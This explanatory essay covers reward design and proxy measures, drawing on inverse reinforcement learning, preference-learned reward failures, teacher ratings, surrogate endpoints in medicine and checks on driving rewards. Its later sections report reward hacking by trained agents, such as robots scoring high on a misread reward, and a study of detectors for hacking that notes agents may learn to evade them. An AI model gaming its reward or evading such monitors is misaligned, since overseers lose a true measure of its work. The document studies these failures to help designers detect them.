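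In an invented example with two features, the top agents solve 90% of problems and end 10% of calls within a minute. The first policy, which acts at random, solves 30% and ends 30% within a minute. The weights are then 0.95 for solving a problem and −0.32 for a very short call, and the top agents' margin is 0.63. Training on these weights produces a policy that solves 95% of problems and has no very short calls. In the next round the weights are 0.42 and 0.91, so very short calls now earn a reward, because the new policy has fewer of them than the top agents do. The algorithm stops because the margin is now 0.07, below the tolerance of 0.1.

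The designer can then inspect the policies and pick one, or mix them. Using the random policy on 12% of days and the trained one on the rest gives averages of 87% and 4%, the closest that any mixture comes to the experts. The guarantee is:

difference in true reward ≤ (length of the true weights) × (distance between the averages)

The distance here is 0.07, so the mixture earns at most 0.07 less than the experts for any true weights of length at most 1. The designer doesn't need to learn the true weights to get this guarantee, and the final weights of 0.42 and 0.91 aren't an estimate of them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents matching the features as a practical substitute for recovering the true reward.

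The number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of possible situations. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible reward, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 95% certainty. This estimate is very conservative. In their driving simulator, which also had 15 features, two minutes of driving was enough to reproduce each of five styles. The table shows three of them.

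| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Weight on collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid other cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The third driver wasn't trying to hit anyone, but the weight on collisions still came out slightly positive. The learner's behaviour was right even though the inferred goal was a little wrong. (The researchers also chose each policy by looking through the results of 30 rounds, so the algorithm had some help.)

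Abbeel and Ng also tested the method on a large grid where a few regions had rewards. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than three simpler ways of copying the expert. One of those acted at random in any square the expert hadn't visited, so it wasn't a strong baseline.

### Allowing for imperfect performers

The mixture in the example matches the experts' averages but does not behave like them on any single day. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that several policies can have the same feature averages, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many sets of weights can lead to those averages.

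*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by assuming that people usually choose well but not always. The probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its total reward:

P(course of action) = exp(its reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all courses of action

If an agent can handle a call in three ways, worth 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that she will choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable. It raises a feature's weight when the performers show more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers it when they show less. It stops when the predictions match the performers' average features, so it also has the same performance guarantee. Of all the ways to match those averages, it chooses the most random, which assumes nothing else about the performers.

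The method suits records of ordinary people, who make mistakes. Researchers used it to learn route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from Pittsburgh taxis.

### Who chooses the features?

Someone still has to decide what to measure, so the problem of choosing traits remains. Abbeel and Ng supplied their features by hand and listed automatic selection as an open problem. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built features automatically and demonstrated the resulting policy on a stretch of highway that wasn't in the training data. But an automatic method can only build features from the measurements it has.

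A useless feature does less harm when a learner matches features than when a manager puts it in a bonus. Agents who are paid for using customers' names will use them constantly, but a learner that matches features will use names about as often as the top agents do. In the grid experiment, irrelevant features mainly increased the number of demonstrations the learner needed.

Leaving out an important feature is more serious. If the manager measures only call length, a learner can match the top agents' six-minute average by immediately hanging up on half the customers and spending twelve minutes with the rest. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss is at most proportional to the part of the true reward that the features miss, so the bound is reassuring only if that part is small.

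Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't correct for how the designer chose the performers either. If the top five were lucky gamblers, the method would produce a reward function that favors gambling.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

A driver who slows down near a school may value children's safety, fear a fine, or like driving slowly. Drivers with these three motives look the same while the speed cameras are there. If the council removes the cameras, the driver who feared a fine speeds up, while the one who likes driving slowly does so even on an empty motorway.

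Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, and neither does potential-based shaping, which adds the same total to every policy's return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which ambiguities matter under the three most common assumptions about performers.

If performers choose noisily, in either of two standard ways, then with unlimited data every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one is used as long as nothing changes. If performers always choose the best action, the reward functions that fit can have the same best policy but rank the others differently. Mistakes are informative because they show how much the options differ in value. The share of calls on which an agent picks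 one fix over another shows how much more she values it, but if she always picks it, we learn only that she prefers it.

The harmless ambiguities become harmful when conditions change. Suppose a restart fixes a certain fault half the time, and the agents act as if suggesting one is worth 1 point on average. They might get 2 points when the restart works and 0 when it fails, or the reverse. Both rewards average 1, so both fit the agents' behaviour equally well. If a software update then makes restarts work 90% of the time, suggesting one is worth 1.8 points under the first reward and 0.2 under the second.

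Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the way the world responds changes even slightly in one situation, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour can include some that differ from each other as much as possible in the new conditions. The same is true if the learner discounts later rewards at a different rate from the performers.

### Errors in the model of the performer

An algorithm that infers people's goals from their actions has to assume how the two are connected, and that assumption is always partly wrong. For example, people often give too much weight to the near future and avoid risks that would benefit them on average.

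Some wrong assumptions about how performers choose do little damage. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of earlier work by the same researchers, an algorithm that assumes the exponential formula still finds the best policy when the performer picks the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. It also works when performers are more or less careful than it assumes. An algorithm that assumes perfect choices does not tolerate such errors.

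Other small errors can be very damaging. Suppose an inferred reward includes 90 points for entering a certain place and a penalty of 10 for each later step spent there. If the performer's discount factor is 0.9, the penalties total −90 after discounting, and someone who stays there gains nothing overall. The inferred function could therefore include these rewards even if the performer doesn't care about the place. With a discount factor of 0.91, someone who stays there loses about 11 points, and with 0.89 they gain about 9. Multiplying the bonus and the penalty by a thousand makes the error a thousand times larger, but the two still cancel at exactly 0.9. This is why Skalse and Abate find that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to an inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. A tiny error about how the world responds can have the same effect.

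These are worst cases, and they don't show how often an algorithm would go so badly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the observed behaviour can cause a large error in the reward, but their proof relies on performers who hardly care about anything, which they acknowledge is unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the performer caused large errors but a more accurate model reduced them. A better model is therefore worth having, although it doesn't guarantee an accurate reward.

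Performers may also act differently because they know that someone is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns designers to expect this, since a person who is teaching may depart from what an expert would normally do to make the goal clearer. For example, a top agent who knows that trainees will hear her calls may explain every step aloud. An algorithm that treats those calls as ordinary work would infer that she values long explanations.

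### Can simplicity separate goals from mistakes?

More basically, a mistake and an unusual goal can produce the same behavior. A support agent who tells every customer to restart may want to solve problems but be careless, or may want to keep calls short and be succeeding.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including all their biases. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because a different planner can account for what they do there as well.

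Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they argue that the simplest explanations of human behaviour are absurd. One is that people have no goals and just act as they do. Another is that people value each action for its own sake. A third is that people hate everything they do and always choose the worst option. Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account has to describe people's goals and biases, so it takes a longer program.

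A realistic account of a person's behavior can also be reversed, so that the person wants the exact opposite and is consistently wrong about how to get it. Reversing both the goals and the planner makes the program barely longer, so we can't rule out the reversed account by preferring simpler programs.

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some contrived languages, but argue that it holds in reasonable ones. Another objection is that many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time, which would make the planner easier to identify. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

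People infer each other's goals all the time, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone can't supply, and that an algorithm needs some of these too. Researchers could try to learn people's biases separately from their goals, but Skalse and Abate report that an attempt by Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties.

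For the support desk, an obvious and suitable assumption is that good agents are mostly trying to solve customers' problems. This rules out the absurd explanations, but the manager already knew it. Inference is more useful for the details, such as how long an agent thinks a difficult fault is worth pursuing.

### Rewards learned from rankings

Designers can avoid some of these assumptions by learning a reward from people's choices between pairs of performances, as developers do when training reward models for language models. The performers don't have to be experts, because comparing two poor attempts is still informative.

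Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward so they could check the results. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons.

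| Task | New comparisons judged correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots had learned to score well on the wrong reward. In the reaching task, the failing robot scored 45.0 on the learned reward and the successful one scored 3.4. The failing robot folded its arm and spun very fast, because fast movement had been slightly more common in good attempts. In the feeding task, almost every attempt had approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back had usually brought it closer to the mouth. The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The spoon's position is another trait that was informative within the observed range but harmful beyond it.

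Several things made the problem worse:

- *Irrelevant measurements.* In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, that the reward model could see.
- *Noisy comparisons.* Performance dropped sharply when the simulated judges made random errors or gave too much weight to the end of an attempt. Accuracy on new comparisons barely changed, and one model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.
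- *Missing causes.* In a separate feeding test, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model couldn't see the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information had damaged the reward rather than the robot's ability to do the task.

Scratching remained difficult even with more data, a larger model, perfect comparisons and no irrelevant features. Success rose greatly only when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether a proper scratch had happened, which in effect gave the reward model a definition of success.

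Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for leaving the range of behaviour covered by the comparisons. The robot then performed worse, apparently because it exploited errors in the network that estimated the penalty. The penalties tested by Laidlaw and colleagues worked much better, so the benefit seems to depend on how the designer measures the departure. Collecting new comparisons of the robot's current behaviour may help more, although Tien and colleagues explored this only briefly.

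### Showing novices an expert's inferred reward

The experiments so far trained programs. *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rucker, Watson and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an expert's inferred reward could help other people, which is closer to what the support desk manager wants to do.

The researchers built a 15-second browser game in which players moved the cursor to touch targets. About five targets appeared each second, and each vanished after one second. Players knew only that they should score as many points as possible, but the researchers measured performance by the number of targets touched. This let the researchers change the points without changing the true objective.

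The researchers picked one high performer and one low performer from 100 candidates. The high performer had touched 64 and 58 targets in two games, and the low performer had touched 20 and 21. They inferred two reward functions from each player. The reward functions used the target's position and the cursor's speed, direction and acceleration as features. New players first played a game with every target worth one point. In the second game, the control group kept those points, while the others saw targets filled in according to one of the four inferred rewards, with fuller targets worth more. The table shows the average number of targets touched in the second game.

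| Points in the second game | Experiment 1 (1,078 players) | Experiment 2 (2,021 players) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One per target (control) | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| High performer, first reward | 35.1 | 33.4 |
| High performer, second reward | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Low performer, first reward | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| Low performer, second reward | 30.0 | 33.0 |

In the first experiment, one of the high performer's rewards helped significantly (p = 0.035 after correcting for two tests). But the researchers had recruited each group at a different time instead of assigning players at random. When they randomised the second experiment, neither of the high performer's rewards had a significant effect. The only significant gain came from the low performer's first reward (p = 0.034).

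Rucker and colleagues conclude that inferred rewards can improve human performance. The evidence is weak, because the reward that worked changed between experiments, and the second result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four rewards. The success of the low performer's reward is less surprising than it seems, though. A computer trained to maximise it touched far more targets than the low performer had, and nearly as many as one trained on the high performer's first reward. The low performer may have been aiming for sensible targets but reaching them slowly.

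In the game, a computer trained on a simpler reward, one point per target, did better than computers trained on any of the inferred rewards. When the designer can count the result immediately, inferring an expert's goal adds little. It might help more in a long task with a delayed result, but a 15-second game can't test that.

People also have to understand a reward before they can follow it. Rucker and colleagues removed negative values, cut off the highest ones and smoothed sudden changes to make the points easier to read. As a result, the displayed rewards no longer exactly matched the inferred ones.

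### When does an inferred reward transfer better than a copy?

The usual argument for inferring goals is that they often stay the same when the actions needed to achieve them change. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. For example, if a road closes, a learner that only copied a taxi driver's turns would still drive up to the barrier, but one that knew the driver wanted the fastest route could plan another.

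Skalse and Abate's results show that an inferred reward isn't guaranteed to transfer to new conditions, since it may have fitted the old ones for the wrong reason. Transfer is more likely when the designer has watched performers under different conditions. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining several environments reduces ambiguity about the reward. At the support desk, the manager could compare a fault that a restart usually cures with one that it rarely cures. If agents suggest restarts mostly for the first, they probably value a working device. Watching the same driver on streets with and without cameras would similarly distinguish concern for safety from fear of fines.

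The features must also keep their meaning when conditions change. "Problem solved" still describes the agents' goal after the company launches a new product, but "asks for the error code" doesn't if the new product has no error codes. The learner needs to know, or be able to find out, what its actions will do in the new conditions. Otherwise it can't plan well even with the right goal, and copying someone who already works in those conditions would be easier.

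Even the right reward may not be enough. In the game CoinRun, agents are correctly rewarded for getting the coin, but the coin is always on the right during training, so the training levels don't distinguish getting the coin from running to the right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents can learn to run to the right instead, and then fail when the coin is somewhere else.

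## How can a designer test whether a trait is safe to reward?

A designer can test a trait before building it into a reward. The table lists four tests, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the successes with the failures | The trait is just as common among those who failed | Success causes the trait, or a common cause produces both |
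| Check that the trait comes before the success | Success causes the trait | A common cause |
| Change the trait for randomly chosen performers | A common cause | People fake or overdo the trait once it pays |
| Reward the trait on a small scale and measure the true objective separately | Faking and overdoing, during the pilot | Tricks that appear later or under more pressure |

The support desk manager can run the first two tests on his existing records. He counts the agents, out of all forty, who ask several questions before attempting a fix, then checks whether those who did so in their first month solved more problems later. Looking at the first month helps rule out habits that come from success, such as sounding confident. It doesn't rule out the effects of product knowledge, because an agent may know the product before starting the job.

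In a randomized trial, the manager tosses a coin for each agent and teaches the habit to half of them. The two groups then know the product equally well on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the teaching. If agents copy the colleagues they sit with, he should toss the coin for whole teams.

In a pilot, the designer pays some randomly chosen agents for each question and compares how many problems they solve with how many their colleagues solve. The bonus should not depend on solved problems, so that nobody gains by distorting the count. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of problems solved from 65% to 70%, he needs about 1,400 calls in each group, and more if calls by the same agent tend to have similar outcomes.

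### Why teaching a trait and paying for it can differ

Teaching a trait shows agents a better way to do the job, while a bonus for it gives them a reason to display it however they can. The table shows possible results from a hypothetical trial.

| Group | Questions per call | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 2 | 66% |
| Taught which questions to ask | 4 | 74% |
| Paid for each question | 7 | 62% |

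According to the manager's earlier curve, seven useful questions would solve 71% of problems, slightly below the rate for four. The remaining nine points of the drop come from faking, such as asking for the customer's name twice. If the manager had tested only teaching, the bonus would have looked like a good idea.

Paying agents can also work better than teaching them, if they already know which questions to ask but don't bother to ask them. The manager can't tell in advance whether it will, so he needs to test the payment itself. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied is evidence only about teaching, because nobody paid agents to follow it. A pilot can still miss tricks that take time to discover and spread, as they did at Wells Fargo.

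### Good management in Indian textile plants

Firms with certain management practices tend to be more productive. But as J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* points out, profitable firms may find those practices easier to adopt. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested whether the practices themselves raise productivity, using a randomized trial at 17 textile firms near Mumbai with 28 plants between them.

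The study covered 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording defects by type and servicing machines before they break. Consultants spent a month assessing each plant and recommending changes, then four more months helping 11 randomly chosen firms make them.

The plants that got this help increased their use of the practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 for the comparison plants, which had received only the recommendations. Within a year, their output was 9.4% higher and their productivity 16.6% higher relative to the comparison plants. Defects fell by about half, and the researchers estimated the extra profit at $325,000 per plant per year.

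In 2017 the team went back, and Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, reported how much had survived.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants that got help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Comparison plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The raw gap between the groups shrank from 20 points to 14, although the researchers estimated it at about 20 in both years after adjusting for each plant's starting score. The firms that got help had also copied many of the practices to their other plants.

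Those firms had 51% more looms per worker than the comparison firms, relative to where they started. Bloom and colleagues couldn't afford to measure output again, so they used the correlation between looms per worker and output per worker in a survey of 113 local firms to estimate that output per worker was 35% higher. Because this estimate depends on a proxy, it is weaker evidence than the first year's results.

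The experiment tested all 38 practices together, so it can't show which ones helped. The practices that firms kept give some indication. No plant that adopted preventive maintenance or a system for disposing of old stock later gave it up, while many stopped displaying written procedures on the factory floor. But a dropped practice wasn't necessarily useless. In the plants that had received help, more than half of the dropped practices were abandoned because a new plant manager had arrived.

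The trial included only 17 firms, so all these estimates are uncertain. It is still good evidence that the practices cause better results when someone teaches them. It doesn't show what would happen if a government paid plants a subsidy for each practice they adopted, because a plant could then hold the daily quality meeting without discussing anything.

### Rating teachers on what observers see

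The Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching programme attached rewards to observed practice. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation designed it, and three American school districts and four charter school organisations ran it from 2009 to 2016 at a cost of $597 million. Observers scored lessons against a list of good teaching practices. Each teacher's rating combined those scores with a measure of growth in student achievement, and the ratings influenced pay, promotion and dismissal.

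The research organisations RAND and the American Institutes for Research evaluated the programme. In their final report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018) found that it had not achieved its goals for student achievement or graduation. With minor exceptions, students did about as well as those at similar schools elsewhere. Their summary, *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (2019), lists the exceptions: high-school English improved in Pittsburgh and in the charter schools, but mathematics in grades 3 to 8 got worse in the charter schools.

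Meanwhile, the ratings rose, and by the end most sites classed only 1% to 2% of teachers as ineffective. An independent measure of teaching showed little sign of improvement, and Stecher and colleagues found some evidence that observers had become more generous. Principals did many of the observations, and a low score could lead to a colleague's dismissal. Observers may therefore have inflated the scores, which a designer could miss by watching only the performers.

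The evaluators offer several explanations for the disappointing results:

- The sites never fully carried out the planned changes to staffing, training and pay.
- They struggled to use the same ratings both to help teachers improve and to decide who got more money or lost their job.
- State tests, budgets and school leaders changed during the programme.
- The reforms may have needed more time, or the theory behind them may have been wrong.

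In the interim report *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg, 2016), five of the six estimated effects on achievement were rising, which gave hope for the explanation about time. Another year of results didn't show the dramatic improvement the foundation wanted.

Despite its high cost, the programme is fairly weak evidence against rewarding traits. The sites were not chosen at random, and three of the four states introduced their own teacher evaluations at the same time, which meant that many comparison schools were trying something similar. The rewards may also have been too weak to change much. The share of teachers who said that the pay system motivated them to improve ranged from 24% to 72% across sites. A small pilot with randomly chosen schools would have cost far less and been easier to interpret.

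### What medicine learned about substitute outcomes

Medical researchers have long used proxies because tracking deaths is slow and expensive. They often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a substitute such as blood pressure that they expect to change along with the outcome patients care about.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can develop into a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first gave the drugs to each patient and enrolled only those who responded. They then randomly assigned these patients to take a drug or a placebo.

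NEJM Journal Watch gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial early because of the excess deaths, and later stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, for the same reason.

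A smaller trial shows how a surrogate can hide such harm. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients and a placebo to 47. After six weeks, 9 patients on the drug had died and 1 on placebo. Among the patients the researchers could still measure, 8% of those on the drug had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 38% on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was effective against these disturbances and noted that they hadn't designed the trial to study survival. Their comparison left out the patients who had died, much as studies of successful firms leave out the ones that failed.

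In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the true outcome, and the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome once we know the surrogate:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

At the support desk, the treatment is the bonus and the surrogate is the number of questions an agent asks. Suppose agents who ask four questions solve 74% of problems without the bonus and 60% with it. The condition fails because the same number of questions predicts a different success rate once the bonus is introduced.

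The condition is hard to use in practice. Checking it requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. It also requires showing that two rates are equal, and a small study can miss a difference. With 100 calls in each group, the manager would fail to detect a drop from 74% to 64% about two-thirds of the time.

A useful trait can also fail the test. Suppose that asking questions helps agents solve problems, and that the bonus works only by making them ask more. Without the bonus, the agents who ask four questions are mostly those who know the product, but with it everyone asks four. Among agents who ask four questions, those with the bonus then solve fewer problems, even though the bonus has helped the desk as a whole.

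A surrogate that is valid for one treatment may be invalid for another. A different drug could suppress the same heartbeats without the same side effects, and the number of questions could be a good guide to the effect of training but not of a bonus.

### Checking a reward function before training

Designers of programs can find some faults without running a trial, by calculating the reward a function would give to behaviour they already know to be good or bad. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to reward functions from 19 papers on self-driving cars.

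One check is to compare the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Everyone would prefer the parked car. But in an example from Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the reward is +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, so a car that completes four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while the parked car scores 0. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine of the published reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher. The same calculation would have shown that the manager's bonus for short calls paid more for hanging up than for a typical expert call.

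A reward function can correctly rank a crash below staying parked and still favour too much risk. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash earns −50 and staying parked earns 0. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per trip, so it scores higher than the parked car. The break-even point is five successful trips for each crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

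Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine published reward functions and compared it with American crash statistics. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still break even. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine functions was for a racing video game, but the gap is too large for either to matter much.

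A realistic penalty for crashing might teach an untrained driving policy never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

A designer can also check whether a reward describes how to drive instead of what driving should achieve. At least 13 of the 19 papers used rewards that did this, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Good drivers do stay near the centre and avoid changing lanes in ordinary traffic, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from someone driving erratically. One team admitted that its racing cars took worse lines round the track partly because the reward kept them in the centre.

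The remaining checks include looking for important outcomes that the reward omits and for outcomes that it counts twice. All depend on someone thinking of the relevant bad behaviour to compare. For example, a designer who had never imagined a boat circling in a lagoon wouldn't have calculated the score it would earn.

### Tuning the reward by trial and error

Most designers train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward until they like the result. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. The method catches obvious faults, but the finished reward may suit only the algorithm and situations the designer used.

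Booth and colleagues tested this with their game about hunger and thirst. They trained one algorithm with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions, then changed a single setting, such as the learning rate, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means an identical order. When they compared rankings between different algorithms, using 107 reward functions, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

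One reward function appeared to work well with an algorithm called DDQN, giving about 46 steps without hunger per 200-step game, but it gave almost none with another algorithm, A2C. In 30 new runs of each, the averages were about 28 steps for DDQN and 3 for A2C. The gap was real but smaller the second time. Regression to the mean would predict this, since the researchers had picked this reward function for its extreme gap.

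The 30 experts in the study, mostly doctoral students, had the same problem. They tried about four reward functions each and submitted one. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts of the grid, 15 (68%) had *overfitted*, meaning they had rejected a reward function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is fairly generous, because a difference of four steps per game was enough, but some of the mistakes were large. One expert rejected a reward function that gave about 28 steps without hunger when used with DDQN and submitted one that gave 0.2.

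The layout of the grid mattered too. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the experts' reward functions led to the intended behaviour, so most of the faulty ones failed only when the two were further apart. A designer should therefore test a reward with a second algorithm and in situations not used in the tuning. The study covers only one simple game, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

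Designers can also write a separate reward for each environment and have a program infer a common reward that would explain them all. In a study by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, this took people 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the gap between the resulting plans and the best possible plan was 69.8% smaller. In the grid-world part of the study, participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so the task was easier than working out what a good path would be.

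Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the true objective and one to help the agent learn. Knox advises tracking both during training so that the designer can see immediately if the learning reward rises while the true one falls.

### Detecting gaming during training

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to automate this monitoring in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* by combining six detectors. Two compare the proxy reward with the true objective, and others flag sudden jumps in reward, impossible scores or unusual sequences of actions. Experts judged that 21.3% of 2,156 training episodes from video games, simulated robots and other tasks contained reward hacking.

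The combined system caught 81.7% of the episodes that contained hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. In 1,000 episodes like these, 213 would contain hacking. The system would catch 174, miss 39 and raise about 48 false alarms. A simple limit on the ratio of proxy reward to true reward did much worse, with only 42.3% of its alarms correct.

These rates depend on how common hacking is. If only 2% of episodes contained hacking and the system worked equally well, it would catch 16 cases per 1,000 episodes and raise about 60 false alarms, so roughly four in five alarms would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hacking. Shihab and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to evade the detectors. Their comparison with rival methods deserves some caution because they describe the labelled episodes as free of hacking when explaining how they trained one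 of those methods.

Removing either detector that uses the true objective hurt the system more than removing any other. Automatic detection therefore works best for designers who can already measure what they want. When measuring every case costs too much, a random sample can be enough. If the manager phones 50 customers a week to ask whether their problem is solved, each week's figure is accurate only to within about 13 percentage points. After eight weeks, the combined figure is accurate to within about 5, which is enough to notice a bonus that is doing serious harm.
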